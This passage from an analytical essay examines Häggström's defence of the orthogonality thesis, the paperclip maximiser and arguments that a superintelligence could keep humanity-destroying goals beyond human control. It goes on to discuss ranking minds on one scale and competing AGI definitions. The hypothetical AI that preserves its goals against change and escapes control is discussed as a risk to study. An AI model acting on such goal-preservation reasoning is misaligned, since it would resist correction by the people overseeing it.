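There are exceptions, in which an agent's existing goal gives it a reason to adopt a new one. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its goals directly. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser complies, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10 to the power 17 paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom gives less dramatic cases, such as an agent that adopts keeping its word as a final goal so that others will trust it.

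The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He later admitted that this answer was partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he was trying to show.

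### Whether all intelligence is instrumental

Häggström also denies that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. The paperclip maximiser does everything, including considering a new goal, in order to make paperclips. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental.

Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligent Go player could think about killing everyone to improve its chances but not about the value of keeping promises. Häggström replies that calling a thought "accessible" to an agent could mean that the agent can consider it or that the agent would accept it as true. The machine can consider any thought that a person can, but it won't necessarily accept it as true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, and this isn't a limitation. He argues that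 for an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so keeping a promise is not better unless it does so.

The distinction is useful, but his account of "better" is doubtful. The fraudster knows that honesty would be morally better, and he doesn't mean that it would make him richer. A Go-playing machine could likewise understand the word as we do, agree that keeping promises is better, and carry on as before. Häggström himself makes a similar reply when he considers a machine that correctly works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. It could accept the conclusion and ask why it should care.

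He also doesn't need the claim that all intelligence is instrumental. Even if moral reflection is a distinct ability, the standard argument still holds if an agent can have that ability and keep a dangerous goal. Müller and Cannon were right that Bostrom's two definitions differ, but whether the difference damages the argument depends on how moral reflection affects an agent's goals, which we can't settle by definition.

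### Müller and Cannon's answers to readers

Müller and Cannon answered similar objections in an online discussion of their paper. Some readers argued that, under the orthogonality thesis, an agent can think about ethics as much as it likes without its goals having to change. Müller and Cannon had taken the thesis to rule out such thoughts, such as whether a world with much pleasure is better than one with much pain. The readers' interpretation is closer to Bostrom's wording, which is about goals, not beliefs.

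Another reader asked why an instrumental intelligence couldn't improve itself and seize the world's resources. They answered that it would be too limited. A machine would have to be fairly general to threaten humanity, and in their view that much generality would exclude orthogonality. Someone then offered a computable version of AIXI as a counterexample, since it would be superintelligent and keep its goal. They replied that such a system can't reason about goals at all. This is a fair description of AIXI, but it concedes a good deal, because a system that could outwit everyone without reasoning about its goals would be no safer for being unable to reason about them.

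They had meant that a superintelligence would definitely be out of human control, but they conceded that the argument may not need so strong a premise. They also conceded that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other, or of whether an agent needs some fixed goal by which to judge the rest, and Häggström's paperclip argument depends on that last point.

### Moral facts and motivation

Häggström thinks that moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants, is implicit throughout Müller and Cannon's paper, although they say they tried not to assume it. Either way, the dispute largely depends on whether there are moral facts and whether knowing them would change what a superintelligence does.

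If there are no moral facts, a paperclip maximiser makes no mistake by valuing only paperclips, and more intelligence would not lead it to change its mind. If there are moral facts but an intelligent agent can't always discover them, it might never learn that it was doing wrong. If it can discover them but knowing them doesn't motivate it, it would be in the same position as the fraudster. Intelligence by itself would make a machine good only if moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act accordingly.

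Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but admits that it would defeat most of his reasoning, including his answer to Lindenfors. Philosophers disagree about each part. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 56 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 35 per cent towards internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate by their nature. Even internalism is usually weaker than the Tall Order requires. A smoker may judge that he ought to quit and feel some motivation to do so, but keep smoking. To make a paperclip maximiser safe, moral knowledge would have to outweigh all its other goals.

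Humans might not survive even a perfectly moral superintelligence. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, such a machine might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström notes that Bostrom has discussed this possibility and suggested a compromise in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way and use the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

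Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a middle position, in which an agent that keeps revising its goals might settle on any of several stable ones, depending on which goals it started with. Reflection would then rule out some goals without leading every agent to the same one. This seems at least as plausible as either extreme, since thoughtful people abandon some of their aims when they examine them and still disagree afterwards.

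### Which version of the argument is valid

As Müller and Cannon interpret it, the standard argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. Using one meaning throughout would fix this but leave another gap. The orthogonality thesis says only that dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, which doesn't show how likely they are. Häggström tries to close the gap by counting any probability above zero as a risk. Almost everything is an existential risk by that standard, but he adds that he doesn't mean a tiny probability. His own estimate for AI over the next hundred years is about 10 per cent, though he bases it on other work.

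The following version is valid:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will build an AI that greatly exceeds them in virtually all domains, including reasoning about ethics, and that they will be unable to control it.
2. If they do, there is a substantial chance that it will have final goals whose pursuit would destroy humanity, and that it will keep them after reflecting on them.
3. Therefore, there is a real chance that such an AI will destroy humanity.

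This version uses the same broad notion of intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis supports the second premise only by removing the objection that a machine that intelligent could not have such goals.

Those who accept this argument still have to show that dangerous goals are likely, which requires evidence about how developers train AI systems and what goals result. They also have to show that the paperclip maximiser is a good model of a real machine. The maximiser has one explicit final goal and judges everything by it. People have many conflicting goals and are often unsure what they want most, so reflection can change what they do. A machine that learned from human writing might be similar. If so, Häggström's argument that it would protect its present goals is weaker, though reflection might still lead it to terrible goals.

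Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, so Müller and Cannon need a reason to expect reflection to lead it away from goals that would destroy us. The Moral Realism Tall Order would provide one if moral truth favoured our survival. Evidence that developers can reliably give machines decent goals to start with would provide another, but then the safety would come from the developers' work rather than the machine's intelligence.

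## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale of intelligence

Müller, Cannon and Häggström all assume that a machine could be more intelligent than people, though they disagree about what a superintelligent machine would want. Calling one mind more intelligent than another suggests a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and perhaps machines above them. If there is no such scale, it is less clear what it would mean for AI to reach or pass human level.

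### The linear model

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) uses the name "linear model" for the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. In this model, AI begins as narrow AI, which ranks below people because it does only a few things, however well it does them. As it broadens, it reaches human level, which many writers equate with AGI. If it keeps improving, it becomes superintelligent. The model doesn't specify how fast AI improves, but forecasts of an exponential "intelligence explosion" depend on it because they require a single quantity that can grow.

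Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who are philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard.

The standard for machine intelligence shifts because people tend to drop a test once a machine passes it. Chess was widely thought to be a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. John McCarthy reputedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. This shift is not a strong objection, because people who thought that only a broadly intelligent machine could play excellent chess were mistaken, and replacing a poor test doesn't have to change what it was meant to detect.

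The standard is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. Suppose researchers list the types of mental task, give each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Other researchers could use an equally plausible list and get a very different number.

One objection to the human standard is that the choice of humans is unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard. People also have obvious weaknesses, such as doing arithmetic slowly and forgetting what they have learned. The practical reason for choosing humans is that we often want to know whether machines can do human work. But this makes "human level" a bit like "walking distance", a useful measure that reflects our needs rather than a natural boundary.

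Their deeper objection is that the scale doesn't measure any single quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that there is a non-arbitrary way to weight all the possible goals and environments. Recognising objects in a cluttered room and solving word puzzles both take intelligence, but we have little reason to think that they draw on one underlying quantity.

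One argument against ranking minds on a single scale relies partly on Gardner's doubtful claim that human abilities correlate poorly. That claim is unnecessary, because even strong correlations among people would tell us little about the other abilities of a machine with a high IQ score.

### How weights change a ranking

Suppose three systems take tests of language, mathematics and handling objects, each scored out of 1. To get a system's overall score, we multiply each of its results by a weight, which is that ability's share of the total, and add up the products.

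| System | Language | Mathematics | Handling objects | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

System A beats system B by 0.76 to 0.62 when handling objects counts for 20 per cent of the total, but loses by 0.48 to 0.66 when it counts for 60 per cent. Only the weights differ between the two cases. If language and mathematics share the remaining weight equally, the two systems tie when handling objects counts for 37.5 per cent.

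Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the abilities are divided and how hard the tests are. Equal weights for the three abilities put A ahead by 0.67 to 0.63. But someone could reasonably split handling objects into grasping things and using tools. If A scored 0.2 on both and B scored 0.7 on both, equal weights for the four abilities would put B ahead by 0.65 to 0.55. On an easier test of handling objects, A might still score 0.2 while B's score rose to 0.85, which would put B ahead with equal weights for the original three.

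C beats A and B on all three tests, so it ranks first however the tests are weighted. Making a test easier or harder doesn't change this, as long as better performance still earns a higher score. C dominates A and B, which means it is at least as good as each of them on every ability and better on at least one.

### Kelly's claim and Felten's reply

Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He points out that nobody has evidence for ranking parrots, squirrels, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly thinks ranking minds on a ladder is as unscientific as the old ladder of evolution, which put humans at the top even though bacteria have been evolving for just as long.

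The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten compared intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is a much better player than Felten because they are all better than him at each of these skills. He argued that a machine could be smarter than a person in the same way.

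Felten is right that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. If intelligence has many dimensions, some comparisons, such as A with B, have no answer until we say what the comparison is for, but others, such as C with B, have a clear answer.

Many ordinary words, such as "healthy" and "athletic", also depend on several dimensions. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden propose that there are often several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions. If Suzy is healthier than Bill under every acceptable way, she is definitely healthier. If the results differ, it is vague which of the two is healthier. D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider it almost beyond dispute that someone who is better on every dimension is better overall.

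Their account also allows clear comparisons when each system is better than the other at something. Suppose system D scores 0.99 for language, 0.99 for mathematics and 0.55 for handling objects. B is better at handling objects, but its total is higher than D's only if that ability gets more than 72 per cent of the weight. If nobody could defend so large a weight, D is definitely more intelligent than B.

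Comparisons are harder when we know only the order in which systems finished on each test. Suppose three systems finish in the order X, Y, Z in language, Y, Z, X in mathematics and Z, X, Y in vision. X beats Y on two tests out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so majority rule can't rank the three. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining such rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single dimension always decides the result. D'Ambrosio and Hedden don't conclude that words like "intelligent" are incoherent, since the gaps between scores may be meaningful as well as their order, and some pairs of systems may have no overall ranking.

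They also suggest we might ignore unrealistic combinations, such as extremely high verbal intelligence with extremely poor spatial reasoning. That is sensible when comparing people, but a machine could easily have such a combination.

One reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder but may not know which abilities make up intelligence. This is a better objection than Kelly's. C's score of 0.8 for handling objects could be an average that includes a 0.5 for threading needles, and B might score higher on that task. The longer and finer the list of abilities, the harder it is for one mind to dominate another, and people don't dominate dogs if the list includes tracking by smell.

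In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine could be dangerous without surpassing us in every mental ability. He says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because we allow it. The example is doubtful, because in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found that people who practised such a task could match the best-known chimpanzee. But Russell's argument would work with any mental ability at which another species beats us, such as squirrels' memory for acorns.

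### How likely dominance is

Kelly accepts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but predicts that no single machine will be better than us at everything we do. He notes that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

The chance of dominance, where a machine beats a person on every ability, depends on how many abilities there are and how large the machine's lead is. If the machine has a 90 per cent chance of winning on each ability, and the results are independent, it has about a 35 per cent chance of winning on all of ten abilities but only about half of 1 per cent on all of fifty. If its chance on each ability is 99 per cent, these figures rise to about 90 and 60 per cent. Real abilities aren't independent. If they correlate positively, as they do among language models, the chance of dominance is higher than these figures.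 The chance also depends on whether the machine has to beat one average adult or the best specialist in each field.

Trade-offs between abilities make dominance less likely. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as dividing a fixed budget of adjustments among different abilities. In this model, prioritizing one ability holds back the others, unless they share enough structure that improving one also improves another. This theorem is about a simplified model, and developers can increase the budget, so it gives reason to expect that dominance would take a lot of training but doesn't show that it is impossible.

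Developers can also combine specialists. A system that sent language and mathematics tasks to A and physical tasks to B would score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and would dominate both. Kelly might call this a team of machines, but that would make little difference to a person competing with it. The harder problem is recognising which specialist each task needs.

Current systems don't outperform people on every ability, even when the list is fairly short. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of thirteen cognitive functions, the best model outscored all three groups of human participants on nine of them. Models were much weaker at self-awareness and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) than at social or situational awareness. Weak metacognition could make a system worse at determining when to hand a task to a specialist.

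### Savant systems and strange intelligence

An AI could surpass people without ever resembling them. Suppose an AI is far ahead of a typical person in language and mathematics but scores only 0.2 for handling objects, compared with the person's 0.7. As the AI gradually improves, it will still be far ahead in language and mathematics when its score for handling objects reaches 0.7, so it never has the person's ability profile.

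In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems like A "savant systems", which far exceed people in some ways and have serious deficits in others. She includes chatbots that can write a ten-page paper in seconds but sometimes make up facts. Unlike chess programs, these systems can combine material from many subjects, so she regards them as general intelligences. Her term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligences.

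Schneider distinguishes all of these from "strict AGI", a system that behaves indistinguishably from a normal human on cognitive tasks. A chatbot would have to lose some of its superhuman skills to qualify, and she sees no reason for developers to weaken a product to fit a definition. People who expect a humanlike machine to arrive before superintelligence might therefore miss what is already happening.

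Her argument doesn't apply to definitions of AGI that require a machine to do at least as well as people, since a machine could meet them without losing anything. But the weights still determine when it reaches human level. If handling objects counts for 20 per cent, A is ahead of B from the start. If it counts for 60 per cent, A matches B only when A's score for handling objects reaches 0.5.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider that progress need not pass through a humanlike stage, but they note that many autistic people object to the stereotypes attached to the word "savant". They instead use the term "strange intelligence" for intelligence with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unfamiliar to us. Strangeness is a matter of degree, and an octopus is stranger to us than a dog. A system can be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange if it behaves as we do but works differently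 inside. The Turing test measures only outward familiarity in conversation.

### How AI differs from human minds

Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than five hours to read an 80,000-word book, whereas a language model can process it in under a minute. Speed helps less when a task depends on events outside the computer. Kelly observes that discovering how cells age requires experiments as well as thought, and living cells take time to grow old.

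Copying may be a more important difference. Training a surgeon takes many years, and training a second takes just as long. A trained model is a file, so its owner can run thousands of copies, all with the same skills and the same weaknesses. If five doctors each miss a rare disease 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000. Five copies of a model with the same error rate could make the same mistakes and all miss it in one case in five.

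Human working memory holds only about three to seven items, according to research that Schneider cites, while many language models can work with hundreds of thousands of words at once. But a person's long-term memory can keep last week's conversation without effort, while a language model keeps nothing from it unless someone saves notes for the model or trains it further.

People learn language from far less text than language models do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) estimates that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and that developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The comparison favors children a little, because they also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution has prepared their brains for the task. The gap would be smaller by Chollet's measure, which penalizes learners for both built-in knowledge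 and experience. Inefficient learning also matters less commercially when a model can learn something once and pass it on to every copy.

What models learn may not carry over well to new material. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models do well compared with people on questions like those in their training data, but their performance drops quickly on less familiar questions.

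Recent measurements also show uneven ability profiles. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities in several AI systems. Language, social cognition and knowledge of facts and meanings were among the strongest. Object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) and planning actions were among the weakest. Babies show signs of object permanence in their first year, before they can talk. The physical world is harder still for machines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

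The systems had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses across the eight abilities and differed mainly in overall level. A single scale might therefore work quite well for ranking these systems against each other but poorly for comparing any of them with a person.

*AwarenessBench* also reports that scores varied more among models than among groups of people. The gap between the highest and lowest scores on a cognitive function averaged about 45 points among models and 9 among the human groups. Some of this difference may come from comparing individual models with groups of people, since averaging a group's scores hides the differences between its members.

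### What a surprising failure shows

A person who can do calculus can nearly always add fractions, so an employer hiring a mathematician doesn't test for fractions. Making the same assumption about a machine is risky. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident but wrong answer to one that looks very similar. The model's average accuracy does little to predict where such mistakes will occur.

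Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, gives it an absurd label. Critics have taken this as proof that classifiers don't understand what they are labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think these critics are implicitly relying on the linear model, which treats intelligence as a single quantity. On that model, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would show that a system was far below human level, but if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake may show only a specific weakness.

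In a 2019 study, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a classifier would mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures, using the mistaken labels. These labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, even though people can't see them.

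People have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them, because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. Few people would conclude from this that humans lack general intelligence. Similarly, early chatbots often miscounted the letters in a word partly because they received text in chunks of several letters, so the mistake revealed little about their reasoning on other subjects.

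A surprising failure shows that a system is unreliable in at least one situation, and that doing well on a similar task doesn't guarantee success. It can be a good reason not to use the system where a rare mistake would be disastrous, as in flying an aircraft. But one failure is weak evidence of how broadly capable the system is.

A pattern of failures is stronger evidence of a missing ability than a single failure. If a household robot loses track of hidden objects in many rooms, it lacks an ability that much of its work requires. Calling its intelligence "strange" doesn't excuse this. If every failure counted as mere strangeness, no result could show that a machine was less capable than its makers claimed.

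### Realism and pluralism about intelligence

Researchers often draw opposite conclusions from the same failure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) attributes this to two views of what intelligence is. Realists make three claims about it, and pluralists deny all three.

| Question | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
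| What is intelligence? | One universal computational process | Many processes with no common measure |
| How can we understand it? | By discovering the universal process | By studying each process in its own setting |
| Can we rank different systems? | Yes, by how closely they approximate the universal process | No, because there is no universal standard |

Realism differs somewhat from the linear model. Oldenburg and colleagues say that a realist can accept that different systems may be optimal under different limits on time or memory, without claiming that everything can be ranked on a single scale. A researcher can also mix the two views, for example by believing in a universal process but testing abilities separately because nobody can yet measure that process.

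One example pluralists use is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. In a forest, it would do better to use landmarks. Pluralists argue that this leaves realists with a dilemma, because either there is no universal best method or the best method depends on context. Realists can reply that ants and people are both planning a path, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description observers impose on the ants.

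The realists seem to have the stronger argument here. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues put stilts on desert ants that were about to walk home, and the ants overshot the nest because their strides were longer. We can describe this as an error in estimating distance without projecting human goals onto the ants. A universal method could also depend on context, since it might include the instruction to use landmarks where there are any. But a shared problem doesn't prove that a single process produces every solution, so the case doesn't establish realism either.

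Much of an octopus's neural processing takes place in its arms, which raises the question of what its intelligence belongs to. Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists must either deny that this processing is intelligent or accept that intelligence doesn't reduce to a central algorithm. The second option seems harmless, because a process can be unified without happening in one place. A search engine, for example, spreads its work over thousands of computers and still produces one list of results.

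Pluralism also has a problem, because if intelligence is whatever mental strategy lets a creature succeed in its environment, every surviving species with a mind is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes between them. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that other properties would be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how efficient it is in its environment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid the problem by treating breadth as a matter of degree, so they can say that a person is more broadly capable than a chess program without having to rank people against octopuses.

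Realists and pluralists also interpret progress in AI differently. Microsoft researchers took the realist view of GPT-4's weakness at planning, treating it as a missing component that engineers could add. Pluralists tend to see such weaknesses as signs of a basic mismatch between statistical pattern matching and human thought. In their view, rising test scores may show only that developers have become better at optimising for the tests.

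According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists worry most about a superintelligence that pursues its goals in every domain, and look for methods of control that would work for any system. They tend to favour international standards and rules based on a model's general capabilities. Pluralists prioritise harms in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal courts, job losses and misinformation, and prefer separate rules for each use.

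Neither view of intelligence requires these priorities. A realist who thinks superintelligence is centuries away might worry about biased software now, and a pluralist might fear a machine that excels at hacking and persuasion but can't fold laundry. Schneider rejects the idea that AI must become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent, yet she agrees that humanity may have only one chance to control a superintelligence. Laws can also combine the approaches. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulation by use, but it also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable.

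## Definitions of AGI and the verdicts they give

Definitions of AGI differ in what they compare a system with, which tasks they cover and what standard of success they set. These differences mattered little in practice when every AI system fell far short of every definition. They now affect whether the most capable models count as AGI. These models include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

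### The wording of the main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This isn't limited to mental work, so plumbing and nursing count. OpenAI doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, or whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, hours worked or wages earned. According to a 2026 essay by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, the company has elsewhere described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That description doesn't mention autonomy or economic value.

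Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scheme, "Levels of AGI", in 2023. They separate performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Above "No AI", there are five levels of performance, whose thresholds appear in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and Scientific American:

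- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A system can reach any of these levels narrowly or generally. AlphaGo, for example, reaches the "Virtuoso" level only at Go. "Competent AGI" has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes this as the level closest to what most people mean by AGI.

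The word "skilled" makes the standard much higher. Anyone who has taken a month of Hungarian lessons writes the language better than 99 per cent of the world's population, because nearly everyone else knows none. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's Hungarian with that of people who can write Hungarian. But they didn't specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must master to count as general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also criticised them for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five grades instead.

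Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026, when Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They list ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They would give the same tests to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. They set no pass mark for AGI, but they describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample.

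Few people would match such a system. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one in eleven people in the sample would score above the median in all ten faculties. We don't usually conclude that the rest lack general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues require AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They leave out physical skills, and they also leave out economic value, since a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They say a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every area they test, not someone with a college degree, so their standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Their sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Most graduates would probably score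 below 100 per cent and so fall short of this standard for AGI.

Chen and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in February 2026 that machines already have general intelligence. They start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They don't require a machine to master every subject, because no individual has. They also don't require it to be free of mistakes, to work as a human mind does or to set its own goals.

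Other definitions focus on learning or reliability. Toner quotes François Chollet's description of AGI as a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in 2022 that AGI should be flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, including Marcus's and a much stricter one under which an AI must "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans".

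| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Performance or process | Autonomy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Performance | Required | No condition |
| Morris and colleagues (Competent AGI) | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Performance | Graded separately | No separate condition |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with secondary education | Ten faculties | Performance | No separate condition | Evaluators report uncertainty, including variation between runs |
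| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten abilities | Performance, on tests meant to isolate abilities | No condition | Avoiding invented facts earns 4 points in 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | Individual people | Almost all cognitive tasks | Performance | Not required | Mistakes allowed |
| Chollet | People learning the same task | New tasks | Efficiency of learning | No condition | No condition |
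| Marcus, 2022 | Humans, unspecified | Broad, unspecified | Not specified | No condition | At least human |
| "Smartest humans" | Everyone | All cognitive skills | Performance | No condition | No condition |

Small differences in wording can change whether a system counts as AGI. Toner quotes a definition from Google DeepMind that covers "most cognitive tasks" and another from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that covers all the cognitive capabilities people have. A system with one serious gap could meet DeepMind's definition but fail Hassabis's.

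### The Hendrycks score

Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities and divide each into parts worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), understanding other people's beliefs (2), planning (1) and working out an unstated rule from feedback (1). GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding beliefs, half marks for induction and none for working out the unstated rule, for a total of 7 out of 10.

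| Ability, out of 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points are for seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, rather than for better thinking. GPT-5 did not improve on speed or on either kind of long-term memory.

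Graders have to score each model by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give sample questions, and graders can use whatever tests are best at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically for the tests, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

Equal weights also make abilities interchangeable in the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories. Its speed earns nine points towards AGI, even though it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 overall and still have a disabling form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

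Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change how we combine the scores. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a very low score pulls down the whole result. Suppose a system has full marks in nine abilities and can't store long-term memories at all:

$$\text{average} = \frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90 \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \left(100^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0$$

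If the system's memory score improved from 0 to 1 per cent, its average would rise to 90.1 and its geometric mean to 63. Similarly, raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30 per cent would lift its average only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean from 0 to 54.

Fourati avoids zeros by replacing them with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. That result depends heavily on the number he chose. The system with nine perfect scores would get 50 if a zero counted as a thousandth of full marks, and 25 if it counted as a millionth. His preferred measure averages many kinds of mean, from the ordinary average to ones that penalize low scores even more than the geometric mean does. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. He notes that these are close to the models' results on some difficult reasoning tests. This is weak support for the measure, because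 a percentage on a set of puzzles doesn't measure the same thing as a percentage of human ability, and other tests would have given other figures.

A zero for the whole mind also seems wrong in the one human case that comes close. H.M., who could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery, would have lost most of the points for storing memories. His IQ remained above average, and he could hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he needed someone to look after him for the rest of his life. The average is the better guide to whether he was intelligent, though the geometric mean is better for judging whether he could have held a job.

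The choice of mean affects how close to AGI a system appears, and therefore how soon people expect AGI. It doesn't change which systems count as AGI, because either mean gives 100 only to a system with full marks in all ten abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Whether he was right depends on the definition:

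| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | They already counted earlier, weaker models |
| Morris and colleagues | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI is plausible but unproven | Nobody has compared it with skilled adults on an agreed range of tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | No verdict | They set no pass mark, and there is no published profile |
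| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not established | It would need 100, and there is no published score |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | It can't do most physical work, and autonomy is doubtful |
| Chollet | Disputed | Its result on new puzzles depends on the software around it |
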